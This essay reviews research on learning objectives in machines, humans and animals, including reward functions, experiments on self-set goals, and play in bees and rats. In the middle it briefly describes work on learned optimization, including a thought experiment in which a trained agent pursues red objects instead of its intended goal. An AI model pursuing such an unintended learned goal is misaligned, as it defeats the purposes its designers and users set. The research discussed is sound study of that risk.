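# Do Brains and Machines Set Their Own Learning Objectives?

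## What is an objective function, and who sets it?

An objective function is a rule that scores a learner's performance with a single number. The number might be the average error of a weather forecast, the points a program scores in a video game, or the share of photographs a classifier labels correctly. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) distinguishes learning from other kinds of change by whether the change improves this number, at least on average or in the long run. Years of wear also change a robot, but this doesn't count as learning because it doesn't improve the robot's performance.

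In machine learning, an engineer usually writes down the objective before training starts. People don't seem to work like that. One of Gershman's examples is Bruce Masters, who by 2014 held the record for most pubs visited, with 46,495. No teacher set him this task and it met no obvious practical need, yet he must have pursued it fairly efficiently. Cases like his raise two questions about any learner, living or artificial. The first is whether a designer, evolution, or the learner itself sets the objective. The second is whether there is an objective at all, in the sense that the changes inside the learner actually improve some number.

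### One step of learning

"Objective function" is the general term, and it helps to distinguish it from the more specific ones. A loss (or cost) function is an objective that the learner should minimize, such as prediction error. A reward function gives each situation or outcome a number, and the learner tries to maximize the total. *Deep Learning Discussion 1*, a teaching exercise by Kording, Ungar and Sahoo for students of deep learning, is less strict and treats "cost function", "loss function" and "objective function" as synonyms.

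Deep learning trains neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) observed that designers specify three components of such a network and leave training to determine the computation it ends up performing. The three components are the objective function, the learning rule by which the weights change, and the architecture: which units connect to which, and how they combine their inputs. Richards and colleagues proposed that neuroscientists describe brains in the same terms. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on computational models of altered states of consciousness, counts training data as a fourth thing to vary.

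A learner with a single weight is enough to show the parts working together. Its architecture is trivial: it outputs the number w, whatever happens. The right answer is 2, and the loss is

L(w) = ½(w − 2)²

which is zero at w = 2 and grows on either side. Training starts at w = 0, where the loss is ½ × 4 = 2. The learning rule is gradient descent. The gradient of a function is the direction in which it rises fastest, and gradient descent steps the opposite way. With one weight the gradient is just the slope, w − 2, which at the start equals −2. With a step size of 0.1, the update is

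w = 0 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.2

and the loss falls from 2 to ½ × (1.8)² = 1.62. On the next step the slope is −1.8, so w moves to 0.38 and the loss to about 1.31. Each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. A large network does the same thing with billions of weights at once.

The number 2 doesn't come from this arithmetic. If we replaced it with 5, the same rule would move the weight towards 5. The objective doesn't determine the rule either, since a learner could change w at random, keep only the changes that lower the loss, and reach the same value less efficiently.

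Choosing the objective is harder than the toy case suggests. Suppose a designer wants a network to turn photographs of faces into lists of numbers, so that two photographs of one person get similar lists. The obvious cost, as Kording and colleagues set up the exercise, is the distance between the lists for two photographs of the same person. A network can drive that cost to zero by giving every photograph the same list, which is useless. The repair brings in a photograph of somebody else. Call the first photograph a, the second picture of the same person p, and the stranger n. The cost becomes

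max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α, 0)

where d is distance and α is a margin. Now the network has to pull the matching pair together and push the stranger away, and once the stranger is farther off than the match by the margin α, pushing harder gains nothing.

Another exercise in the same tutorial asks for a network that predicts the firing of neurons in a motorcyclist's motor cortex. The designers assume that the number of spikes in each 50-millisecond bin follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random independent events. They train the network to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded counts, given its predicted rates. If the spike counts don't follow that distribution, the network is optimizing the wrong objective.

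### Rewards, values and goals

These losses need a correct answer to compare the output with, such as a label naming the person in a photograph. Reinforcement learning deals with problems where nobody has the correct answer. An agent acts, its situation changes, and it receives a reward, which is often zero. It has to discover by trial which actions bring the most reward over time.

An agent walks along a corridor of three rooms, A, B and C. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching C, which ends the walk, and nothing for the other rooms. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, here "always walk forward". The value of a room is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards discounted, meaning that they count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, then C has a value of 1, B has 0.9 and A has 0.81. Values also depend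 on the policy. An agent that turned back half the time would reach C later, so A would have a lower value.

The agent doesn't know these values at first. It starts with estimates of zero and corrects them with the reward prediction error, which is the reward received, plus the discounted future reward it now expects, minus what it had expected. On the first walk, the error is zero until C, where it is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the agent corrects its estimates by the full error, C now has a value of 1, so on the second walk the move from B to C produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. On the third walk, the move from A to B produces an error of 0.81. After that, every error is zero and the estimates stop changing. If C then stops giving a reward, the error there is 0 − 1 = −1.

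The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. This is called the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) sets out the conditions a set of preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, but neither affirms nor refutes it. One condition is independence, which means that if you prefer plan Y to plan X, you should still prefer Y when a coin toss might replace either plan with the same third option.

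*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) describes an ordinary goal that can violate this requirement: gathering food while keeping risk within a budget. Using invented numbers, suppose an animal can tolerate a 10% risk of death. Bold foraging yields 10 units of food at 20% risk, and timid foraging yields 4 units at 10%. Bold foraging exceeds the risk budget, so the animal prefers timid foraging. Now suppose the animal tosses a coin each time and stays safely at home on tails. Bold foraging then averages 5 units at 10% risk, and timid foraging averages 2 units at 5%. Both are within budget, so the animal now prefers bold foraging.

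A designer can't quite fix the reward by subtracting a penalty for risk. If the penalty is half a unit of food per percentage point of risk, bold foraging, staying home and any mixture of the two all net exactly zero, so the reward doesn't single out the half-and-half plan. With any smaller penalty the animal always forages boldly, and with any larger one it never leaves home.

So the hypothesis covers a great many goals but not all of them. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* raises a separate doubt, that even if a sufficiently tailored reward function could express any goal, writing one down might not explain why an agent pursues the goals it does.

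Part of the trouble is that "goal" has several meanings. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that in reinforcement learning it can mean either maximizing total reward or a concrete accomplishment like grasping a spoon. Psychologists haven't agreed on a definition either. *What's the Goal?*, an article on the role of goals in mental illness, lists earlier proposals that range from a desired state to a reward function to a whole set of task rules. The concrete sense is the useful one for discussing self-set goals, which a learner adopts without a teacher or designer assigning them.

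### What the designer fixes

In ordinary deep learning, the designer fixes the loss formula before training, and the network cannot edit it. In reinforcement learning, the designer fixes where the reward comes from. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the method relies on the user to define the reward function.

Designers often can't write down what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats this as the normal case, in which the designer's true preferences over outcomes are too complex to codify and the agent optimizes a proxy instead. One way to get a proxy is to fit a neural network to people's choices, as is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, a network learns to predict their picks, and its output serves as the reward for training a second network. Although this reward is learned,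 the second network had no part in choosing it. The designer decided whose choices to collect and how to fit the first network to them.

Other parts of the system can change while the objective stays fixed. The weights change at every training step. The data can change too, and a reinforcement learner partly produces its own, since its actions affect what it observes next. Users can also state different goals in a prompt. A language model can write a limerick and then check a tax form with the same weights and no change to the loss that trained it. Only its input has changed, so this flexibility doesn't show that the model sets its own objective.

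Gershman calls an objective exogenous if its definition includes no feature of the agent, so that it could apply to any agent. He calls it endogenous if the definition depends on the agent's own state, such as what the agent expects it can achieve. His "subjective function" is an endogenous, higher-order objective that selects the agent's goals. In a machine built this way, the agent would set its own goals, but a programmer would have set the rule for choosing them.

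### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that a system "has an objective" may mean that the system computes the objective internally, that an observer can describe the system's changes as reducing or raising some function, or that the system represents a goal and pursues it. People often switch between these meanings, but evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

The one-weight learner shows how these differ. Its update simplifies to "move a tenth of the way towards 2", which a device can follow without squaring anything or calculating the loss. An observer can still correctly describe every step as reducing ½(w − 2)². The device does not pursue that objective in any interesting sense, because it does not compare alternatives or predict outcomes. A satellite navigator is nearly the reverse case. It stores a destination, searches through routes and picks the one that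 scores best, but it need not learn anything.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make a related distinction between what a system is optimized to do and what it optimizes for. A bottle cap is optimized to keep water in the bottle, but its designer did all the searching for a way to do that. The researchers consider most networks that classify images similar to the bottle cap, because training reduced the networks' errors but the networks do no searching of their own.

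Hubinger and colleagues also show that an observer can write an objective for any object by assigning a score of 1 when the object does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. A bottle cap then gets a perfect score for behaving like a bottle cap. A description is useful only if it rules something out, for example by predicting how the system will change from an untested starting point. For some learning rules, every proposed loss might fail this kind of test.

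Knowing the training objective doesn't reveal the agent's goal either, if it has one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach doors" and "reach red things" fit the training equally well. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might competently head for the red objects instead of the doors. This is a thought experiment, but it suggests that researchers can test for a goal by changing the circumstances and watching where the agent goes. Testing whether a brain computes an objective means looking for a signal that carries the objective's value. Testing whether the brain's learning reduces a loss means measuring the changes in its synapses (the connections between neurons) and comparing them with those expected from that loss.

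### Three timescales

Who set an objective also depends on the timescale. Over many generations, evolution selects organisms, to a first approximation, for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an organism spreads its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Hardly anyone cares about this fitness for its own sake, and Hubinger and colleagues give the decision not to have children as a possible example of people pursuing their own objectives at its expense. They offer evolution only as a suggestive analogy for training a machine and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

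Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, hypothesize that the brain optimizes many cost functions, which differ between regions and over development. Such objectives might come from the body's needs. Hamidi and Deacon describe theories that derive reward from the need to hold variables such as temperature within safe bounds. Those theories rely on evolution to explain the set points. In artificial intelligence, an engineer sets the objective.

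Some goals are temporary, lasting an hour or a year. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* distinguishes primary rewards like food and water from secondary ones like money, which gain their value by association, and adds a third class, outcomes that matter only because of what a person is currently trying to do. Filling in a crossword answer, for example, is rewarding only while a person is trying to solve the puzzle. All three kinds can motivate one person at the same time. A marathon runner wants water because of her evolutionary history, prize money because of what she has learned it can buy, and a particular finishing time because she chose it as her goal last winter.

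Evolution may well be the ultimate cause of all this, but that doesn't explain why she chose that number. Gershman similarly finds it reasonable to argue that all biological intelligence arose from natural selection, but he thinks the argument is of little practical help in working out the principles of intelligent behaviour.

Laboratory studies can miss the goals people set for themselves. *What's the Goal?* points out that in a standard reinforcement learning task, the researcher fixes the possible situations, the actions, the reward and how far ahead it is worth looking. Outside the laboratory, people often select or infer these themselves, and some continue to do so during experiments. For example, a volunteer told to collect points may mainly be trying to avoid looking foolish.

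## Does a goal that a person adopts work as a reward?

A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours is pleased with 3:58 and disappointed with 4:02, even though neither time brings her a material reward such as food. People learn from rewards through the reward prediction error, so a goal works as a reward if reaching it teaches them to repeat the actions that got them there. A stricter test is whether reaching it also engages the brain circuits that respond to familiar rewards like money.

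Psychologists have tested this with goals that nobody could have cared about before entering the laboratory. Running a marathon in a good time is a poor test because it also brings praise and sometimes prizes.

### Learning from a meaningless picture

In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) had 32 volunteers learn by trial and error which choices were successful. The feedback was points on some trials and an abstract fractal image on others. Before each choice with fractal feedback, the volunteer saw two new fractals, one labelled as the goal, and afterwards one of the two appeared as the outcome. The goal image changed from trial to trial, so it could not gain value by association, the way a banknote does.

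People learned from the fractals, but that alone doesn't show that the fractals were rewarding. A goal image also marks a choice as correct, and a person can memorize correct choices without enjoying them. Brain imaging can help to show whether the images worked as rewards. Neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine respond roughly in line with the reward prediction error, and many of them connect to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. McDougle and colleagues found reliable reward-like signals in these circuits when the goal images appeared. The prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-control, may help to shape this response, since volunteers with stronger prefrontal activity while taking in the goal had more reliable reward signals when the feedback came.

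The match with points wasn't perfect. Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, point out that the prediction error signal for goal images didn't reach statistical significance in the dorsomedial part of the striatum. Comparisons across the whole brain found no difference between goal images and points, but the sample was small, so this is weak evidence that none exists. Another limitation is that the scanner measures blood oxygen, not dopamine itself.

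Volunteers also learned less well from goals than from points, and Molinaro and Collins investigated why. In their task, students saw six pictures, such as vegetables or famous monuments, and had to learn which of three keys went with each. Guessing would be correct about 33% of the time. In some blocks a correct key press produced "+1", and in others the fractal labelled as the goal at the start of that trial.

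Students averaged 79% correct with points and 65% with goals when the goal fractal changed on every trial. In a second group, which had the same goal fractal throughout, the averages were 79% and 76%. The gap was about 1.3 times its standard deviation across students in the first group and 0.4 times in the second. The second group had 93 students. The paper gives 90 for the first, although its statistical tests correspond to a sample of 82.

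The learning gap doesn't seem to come from students forgetting which fractal was the goal. As a check, they had to press an extra key to "collect" each desirable outcome, and they made very few mistakes. The first group was slightly worse at collecting goal images than points, but the students with the biggest drop in collecting weren't the ones with the biggest drop in learning. The second group showed no significant difference in collecting but still had the learning gap.

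Memory load explains more of why students learned more slowly from goals than from points. Holding a new goal in mind uses working memory, the small store of information a person can keep active at once, and learning the keys uses the same store. Keeping the goal image the same shrank the gap, as expected if memory load contributes to it. Students who did better on a separate working memory test also learned faster. But their scores didn't predict how much slower they learned from goals than from points, so memory load probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

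The remaining explanation is that students cared less about goal fractals than about points. They reported that points felt more rewarding, and those with a fixed goal came to like the goal fractal more than the other one as the session went on. We would expect both results if labeling a fractal as the goal gives it some value at once and experience adds more.

The ordinary reward in these experiments is also only a symbol, a "+1" on a screen, and the students received course credit for taking part. The experiments therefore compare a very familiar sign of success with a brand new one, and they provide little evidence about how either compares with food.

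### What a goal costs to keep in mind

If new goals make learning harder because they occupy working memory, people should learn better once they can recognize success with less of it. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (by the same two psychologists) proposes how this happens. At first, the learner holds the goal in working memory and compares each outcome with it, and a match produces a reward. If the goals stay consistent and have something in common, the learner replaces them with a short rule. The rule then moves into long-term memory and is applied to outcomes automatically, which leaves working memory free for the task. The paper gives the example of a chess novice who starts with particular winning positions in mind, compresses them into "control the center squares", and eventually applies the rule without effort.

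The first experiment varied the number of goals. Students again learned key presses for six pictures, with 12 attempts at each. In the goal blocks, the outcomes came from a set of one, two, three or four pairs of fractals. The screen showed the relevant pair, with labels, at the start of every trial, so students didn't need to remember the others. Accuracy still fell steadily as the number of pairs grew. The 54 students included in the analysis were apparently trying to keep track of the whole set. Even with a single pair, they did worse than with points, by between 3 and 10 percentage points. The effect size was 0.41 by Cohen's d, which divides a difference in averages by the spread of the scores.

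More pairs also mean more chances to mix images up, so the next experiment kept the number of images constant. Each goal block used eight simple figures that varied in shape, color and fill. In the compressible blocks, one feature was enough to pick out the goals, for example "anything filled in". In the incompressible blocks, all three features mattered, because changing any one of them turned a goal into a non-goal. For example, the goals might be a full orange diamond, a full green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle.

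Nobody had told the 51 students in this analysis to look for a rule, but they learned better in the compressible blocks, by 3 to 13 percentage points (d = 0.54). They saw each goal equally often in both types of block.

Students may have learned less in the incompressible blocks only because they misread their feedback, since they were also much worse at recognizing the goals in those blocks (d = 1.40). The researchers counter that the students whose recognition suffered most weren't reliably the ones whose learning suffered most. The benefit of compressible goals also remained after a statistical correction for recognition errors the last time the same picture had appeared. Misreading is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, though a sample of 51 could easily miss a modest correlation between the declines in recognition and learning.

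Further experiments tested simpler explanations. Showing goal images more often didn't improve learning when there were too many to hold in mind, so exposure alone isn't enough. Learning got worse when an image was a goal on one trial and a non-goal on another, even with the number of goals held constant. This is hard to explain if people effortlessly assign value from scratch on each trial. When the goal stayed the same for a whole session, students eventually learned from it roughly as efficiently as from points. This last finding comes from a reanalysis of the fixed-fractal experiment above, so it isn't independent support.

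The evidence for automatic scoring is more indirect, relying on how quickly students collected desirable outcomes. Their average time fell from 422 milliseconds in the early goal blocks to 316 in the later ones, with a sharper fall for compressible goals. Students who were faster in one condition than another also tended to learn better in it. But better learning might be the cause of the faster collection, since a student who already knows the right key expects the goal image and is ready to collect it. The researchers acknowledge this, and have no formal model of how the compression takes place.

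The goals that are easiest to learn from, then, may be the ones with a simple test for success. The paper connects a downside of such goals with "value capture", a philosophical term for people drifting towards a simple number at the expense of the richer value it was supposed to stand for. Somebody who wants to be healthy might end up wanting 10,000 steps a day, because a step count is easier to check than health.

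### When goals and rewards pull apart

In most studies of choice, participants are supposed to pick the most rewarding option, so a brain signal that rises with reward might instead reflect how well the option fits the goal. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated the two by sometimes asking people to identify the worst option instead of the best, so that the least rewarding item fit the goal. Across three behavioural studies and one imaging study, fit with the goal accounted for choices and brain activity better than reward did, although separate signals of expected reward remained.

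If both kinds of value exist, the learner has to combine them. In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) proposed a simple formula for this to explain why people judge an outcome by the alternatives. Suppose you order chocolate ice cream, which you prefer to vanilla, and then notice that the cart also has pistachio, which you like even more. The chocolate is now a bit disappointing.

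The same habit can lead people to choose badly. In an older experiment with 800 participants, one option gave 10 points a quarter of the time, an average of 2.5, and another gave 1 point three quarters of the time, an average of 0.75. Participants first saw the 10-point option paired with a better one and the 1-point option paired with a worse one. When they later had to choose between the two, they chose the 10-point option only 42% of the time.

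The established explanation is range adaptation, in which people rescale each outcome to fit the range available in its context:

adapted reward = (points − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The best outcome in any context then counts as 1 and the worst as 0, whatever the raw numbers. In the rival account, people keep the raw points but add an intrinsic reward for reaching a goal, which the model takes to be picking the best option on offer. The goal signal is all or nothing: 1 for success and 0 for failure. A mixing weight, ω, sets how much it counts:

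combined reward = ω × goal signal + (1 − ω) × points

The learner's reward comes entirely from points when ω is 0 and entirely from having picked the best option when ω is 1. Points are scaled so that the largest payoff is worth as much as reaching the goal.

These two accounts usually predict the same behaviour, so Molinaro and Collins designed an experiment in which their predictions differ. Participants learned about two sets of three symbols. Each set had a low symbol worth about 14 points, a middle one worth about 50 and a high one worth about 86. Sometimes all three symbols of a set appeared together. In pairs, the first set's middle symbol always appeared with the low one, so it was often the best choice available. The second set's middle symbol was never the best choice, because it was always paired with the high one.

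Range adaptation gives both middle symbols the same value, (50 − 14) / (86 − 14) = 0.5, but the goal account gives them different values. The average estimate of ω in this experiment was 0.46. With that estimate, and with points scaled so that 86 counts as 1 and 50 as 0.58, choosing the first middle symbol over the low one yields 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.58, or about 0.77. Choosing the second over the high one yields 0.54 × 0.58, or about 0.31.

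The 50 participants behaved as the goal account predicts. When they had to choose between the two middle symbols, they picked the first one 76% of the time. They also estimated its value at about 56 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the second's at about 39, although both were worth 50. The researchers had registered these predictions in advance, and the pattern appeared again in a new sample of 55. Participants might have treated each pair as a separate context, in which case range adaptation would predict the same preference. But the preference remained in a control study of another 50 people that kept the third symbol and its payoff visible on the screen, which made this explanation less likely.

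Older data sets are less decisive. In the set with 800 participants, the goal account fitted best for 34% of people and range adaptation for 19%. In a study of 75 people that included patients with schizophrenia, the shares were 50% and 39%. In a third set, with 60 people, range adaptation was slightly ahead, 52% to 45%. The two mechanisms could also operate together.

I would not read too much about goals into this, would be the natural reaction of a sceptic, and

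 the sceptic would have a point. Nobody asked the participants what their goals were. The model assumes that everyone wanted the best available symbol, and some may have wanted to finish quickly or click on the prettiest one. Another published model makes an outcome's value depend on its rank among the alternatives, with no mention of goals, and this experiment didn't test it. One detail does favour the goal account. In the data from 800 people, the estimated ω was higher when the screen also showed what the rejected option would have paid (0.60 against 0.53). That information makes it easier to tell whether you picked the best option, so a signal of success ought to carry more weight.

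### Staying with a goal

People may stick with a goal even when a better source of reward comes along, which would be surprising if the goal were just another reward. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) offers a theory of why. In this theory, people weigh pros and cons carefully while choosing a goal. Once they commit to it, progress towards the goal dominates what they value, and they are strongly motivated to finish.

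Some persistence needs no special theory. Suppose you need ten tokens for a prize and have collected six, while a rival prize of equal worth needs five tokens of a different kind. Staying is the better choice because it takes four more tokens and switching takes five. If the rival prize needs only two, switching is better, even though you have already collected six tokens for the first. People sometimes stay even then, and that needs further explanation.

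In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024), Eleanor Holton and colleagues had participants work towards a goal in small steps and repeatedly decide whether to continue or to abandon their progress for a better alternative. Participants tended to stay with the goal too long. While pursuing it, they became less sensitive to the value of the alternatives but stayed sensitive to changes in their current goal. The people who persisted most also directed more attention to things related to their goal in a separate task mixed in with the first.

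The study combined brain imaging of 30 healthy people with tests of 26 patients who had brain lesions. In the healthy group, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is involved in valuing options, predicted how strongly a person would stick to a goal. Patients with damage to this region were less committed and therefore did better at the task. The lesion evidence matters because imaging alone can't show that a region contributes to a behaviour. However, the task made switching easy and the alternatives clear. Sticking to a goal lost points there, but it could be useful in ordinary life, where people who keep reconsidering their goals may never finish anything.

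These findings suggest that a goal affects what a person notices along the way, as well as adding a bonus at the end. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* develops this idea into a theory in which goals determine how people divide up situations. Someone crossing a road needs to know where the crossing is and whether the signal is green, while someone hailing a taxi on the same road needs to know which cars are free taxis. Standard reinforcement learning attaches rewards to a fixed list of situations. In this theory, the list changes with the goal, so a new reward function alone would leave out part of what adopting a goal involves.

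### Who supplied the goal?

All the experiments so far are limited because the experimenter chose the goal, or at least set up the task so that one goal was obvious. A student who learns from a fractal because the word "Goal" appears on the screen shows that an instruction can define a reward, but she didn't invent the goal herself. Even in Holton's task, people chose among goals that the researchers had prepared.

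Children's play is a closer example of people adopting a goal. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, published in 2023, Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz let four- and five-year-olds get things like pencils and stickers in an easy way or a needlessly laborious one. Children who were just supposed to fetch the object chose the easy way. When the same task was presented as a game, children often chose the laborious way. They did something similar when they had to search for an object. Children of this age also inferred that other people were playing when they saw them act inefficiently for no apparent reason.

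The fetching condition shows that the children knew about the easy route and could take it, so those who took the hard one weren't confused. They may still have heard "play" as a request to do something unusual and tried to please the experimenter. The experimenter told them to play, but they had to decide for themselves how to do it.

The playing children acted irrationally if their goal was to get a sticker with the least effort. But if a child has decided to get the sticker the hard way, the winding route suits her goal, and she may follow it with great care. Pursuing a goal efficiently, even when the goal itself is arbitrary, is called conditional rationality. Gershman's record-breaking pub visitor is an adult example.

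Conditional rationality could easily become an empty idea, because an observer can claim that whatever a child did was her goal, as with the bottle cap. To avoid this, the observer has to name the goal first and then use it to predict something new. If a child's goal is to reach the sticker without touching the carpet, then moving a cushion should change her path. She should use the cushion if it helps and ignore it if it doesn't. If she wanders the same way wherever the cushion is, she probably had no such goal.

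In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, published in 2025, Guy Davidson and colleagues studied goals that people invent. They put adults in a virtual child's bedroom with objects such as balls, blocks and a bin, and asked them to make up a game for one player with a way of keeping score. The researchers translated each of the nearly one hundred games into a short computer program that calculates a score from a record of what a player did.

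A simple game might award a point for every ball that lands in the bin. A harder version might require the ball to bounce off the wall first. In the harder version, two throws can end with the ball in the same place but earn different scores, so the reward depends on what happens along the way as well as where the ball ends up. Programs can express such rules easily because they can combine conditions and specify their order. They also make it possible to build new games from parts of old ones. Davidson and colleagues trained a model to do this, and human judges couldn't tell its games from those people had made up, as long as the model stayed close to the kinds of games people had already invented.

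These games are much better evidence of invention than a labelled fractal, because each participant decided what would count as success. But the researchers asked for a game with a score, so it isn't surprising that the results could be written as programs that return scores. A private ambition like "become a kinder person" might fit that format much less well. The study also provides little evidence about whether people learn from the scores they invent, because it examined the content of the games.

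So only one of these experiments collects goals that people invent themselves, and it doesn't measure learning. A direct test would have people make up a game and then compare how well they learn from its score with how well they learn from ordinary points. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* lists self-imposed goals among its questions for future research.

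## Do other animals set goals of their own, and is this a mark of generalist species?

Madame Berthe's mouse lemur, a tiny primate from western Madagascar, gets about 82% of its food from the sugary secretions of one insect's larvae. The grey mouse lemur, which lives in the same forest, gets only about 60% of its food from these secretions and eats more fruit, gum and small animals. Henke-von der Malsburg and Fichtel (2018), in *Are generalists more innovative than specialists?*, treat Madame Berthe's lemur as a specialist, tied to a few foods or habitats, and the grey lemur as a generalist, able to use many.

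There is a simple reason to expect self-set goals to be more common in generalists. A specialist's needs stay the same for many generations, so evolution has time to build in detailed objectives, such as a taste for one secretion and an urge to search the places where it occurs. A generalist keeps meeting foods and places that its ancestors never encountered, so it cannot have inherited objectives specific to them. It would cope better if it could set new objectives for itself. If this is right, humans, who live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, would be the extreme case.

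The inference from new situations to new objectives is weak, because a generalist may only need new ways to meet the objectives it already has. "Get enough energy and avoid being eaten" is a good objective in any forest. In *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, Del Giudice and Crespi (2018) define flexibility as maintaining performance over a broad range of inputs, which an animal can do with one unchanging objective.

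The argument works only if we add that broad objectives give too little guidance from one minute to the next. An animal facing an unfamiliar nut gets no food until the shell breaks, so a temporary goal like "widen this crack" could keep it working in the meantime. But animals might have evolved a simpler solution, such as a general drive to handle new objects.

### Telling a goal from a drive

An inherited drive to play or explore makes a whole type of activity rewarding, whereas a self-set goal is a particular target that the drive doesn't determine. Imagine a crow that spends a week collecting bottle caps on one fence post, while another crow in the same flock lays twigs along a gutter. When a cap falls off, the first crow fetches it by the shortest route. After that week, it loses interest in caps and starts on something else. A drive to handle objects might explain why both crows are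 busy, but it doesn't explain why the first crow chose bottle caps or that particular post.

This imaginary crow meets four criteria: its goal is arbitrary, differs from its neighbour's, is pursued efficiently and is later abandoned. Any one of these alone would be weak evidence that an animal sets its own goals. Del Giudice and Crespi give the example of bacteria that swim towards glucose without representing it, or even the direction they are swimming in, so effective pursuit doesn't require a chosen goal. Animals can behave differently because some are younger or more energetic, and they can stop because they are tired. Useless behaviour can also be a symptom of stress, like the pacing of a caged zoo animal.

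The best evidence would therefore be all four in the same animal, plus a successful prediction of what it does next. For example, if the crow wants caps on that post, it should put them back when an experimenter moves them to the next post. Moving a cushion in a child's path, as suggested earlier, is the same kind of test.

A drive and a goal can also work together, when the drive makes an animal want to do something and the animal chooses what to do. So an animal with a drive to play may also set its own goals, but its playfulness alone doesn't show that it does.

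### Bees that roll balls

In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) gave 45 bumblebees a clear path from their nest to a feeding area with unlimited sugar solution and pollen. Nine wooden balls that could roll lay in an area on one side of the path, and nine balls stuck to the floor were in an area on the other side. Over 18 days, with three hours of access a day, the bees rolled balls 910 times. Every bee did it at least once, and one did it 117 times. Before their first roll, the bees entered the two ball areas about equally often. Afterwards, they entered the area with loose balls 1,467 times and the other area 952 times.

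The balls never produced food, and the bees never extended their tongues or bit them, as they would when searching a flower. Rolling didn't look like misdirected mating either. The males rolled balls 330 times, while the researchers saw only 16 mating attempts, all with female bees. The bees also didn't seem to be clearing clutter, since the balls were well outside the nest and didn't block the path, and bees sometimes rolled them towards it.

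In a separate experiment, 42 bees walked to their food through a chamber that was sometimes blue and sometimes yellow, with balls present for only one of the colours. When the bees later had to choose between empty blue and yellow chambers, their choices shifted towards the colour that had been paired with balls (p = 0.026). The bees preferred yellow overall, but this can't explain the shift, because half of them had found the balls in the blue chamber. Rolling balls, or at least being near them, seems to have been rewarding.

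This is good evidence that the bees were playing, but poor evidence that they set their own goals. They didn't get faster at rolling with experience, so Galpayage Dona and colleagues concluded that the behaviour isn't goal-directed. Speed is an imperfect test, since a bee that likes rolling has no reason to hurry. The paths of the balls are more informative. The balls went in various directions, and bees often kept rolling them after reaching the outer wall, so there was no obvious destination. The bees also didn't prefer any ball colour. In earlier experiments, bees learned to move a ball to a particular place for a reward, so they can aim for a destination.

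The bees differed greatly in how much they rolled balls, but this doesn't show that they had different goals. Their loss of interest depended on age, so it doesn't look like giving up a goal either. In another group, bees at most three days old at the start rolled 11 balls each on average, and bees more than ten days old rolled 4. An inherited drive that is strongest in youth would explain this well, and it might help young bees practise the movements they need to handle flowers.

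### Rats that play hide-and-seek

Rats can learn a game with rules. In *Behavioral and Neural Correlates of Hide and Seek in Rats* (2019), Annika Reinhold, Michael Brecht and colleagues taught adolescent rats to play hide-and-seek with a human in a room of about 300 square feet, with boxes and obstacles to hide behind. Six rats learned to seek and five learned to hide, according to Labroots (2019), a science news site.

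Reinhold first spent a month stroking, chasing and tickling the rats to get them used to her. *The Game That Made Rats Jump for Joy* describes how she then rewarded them with tickles for approaching her across an open room. She made the task harder by hiding partially, then fully while they watched, and finally while they were shut in a box. She taught them to hide in the same way, rewarding them first for leaving the box, then for running to another area, and then for staying in a hiding place. She never gave them food or water for playing.

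Tickling is also a reward, so the absence of food doesn't show that the rats valued the game itself. Massive Science's *Rats love hide and seek* mentions the rats' "joy jumps" and reports that some rats hid again after Reinhold had found them. Hiding again is better evidence that they valued the game, because it apparently delayed the petting that came at the end of a round. But these rats might also have learned that another round leads to more petting, or simply have enjoyed being chased.

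Reinhold chose the game and shaped it step by step, so the rats did not set the goal themselves. The experiment does show that rats can pursue an unusual goal, and switch between two roles in it, without food rewards. It is doubtful, though, that the goal is arbitrary for a rat. In a statement published by the neuroscience centre ECN Berlin, Brecht suggests that rats are so good at the game because hiding and searching matter for survival, and that they use it to practise. Rats would give evidence of a self-set goal if they changed the rules without training, for example by adding a detour that brings no extra tickles and then sticking to it.

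### Working for food that is free

Many animals will work for food even when the same food is freely available, which biologists call contrafreeloading. *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)* lists rats, pigeons, pigs and rhesus macaques among the species that do it. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* reports that captive maned wolves got half their diet from food scattered in vegetation, although a tray of food was available. Similarly, the children took a laborious route to a sticker when doing so was part of a game.

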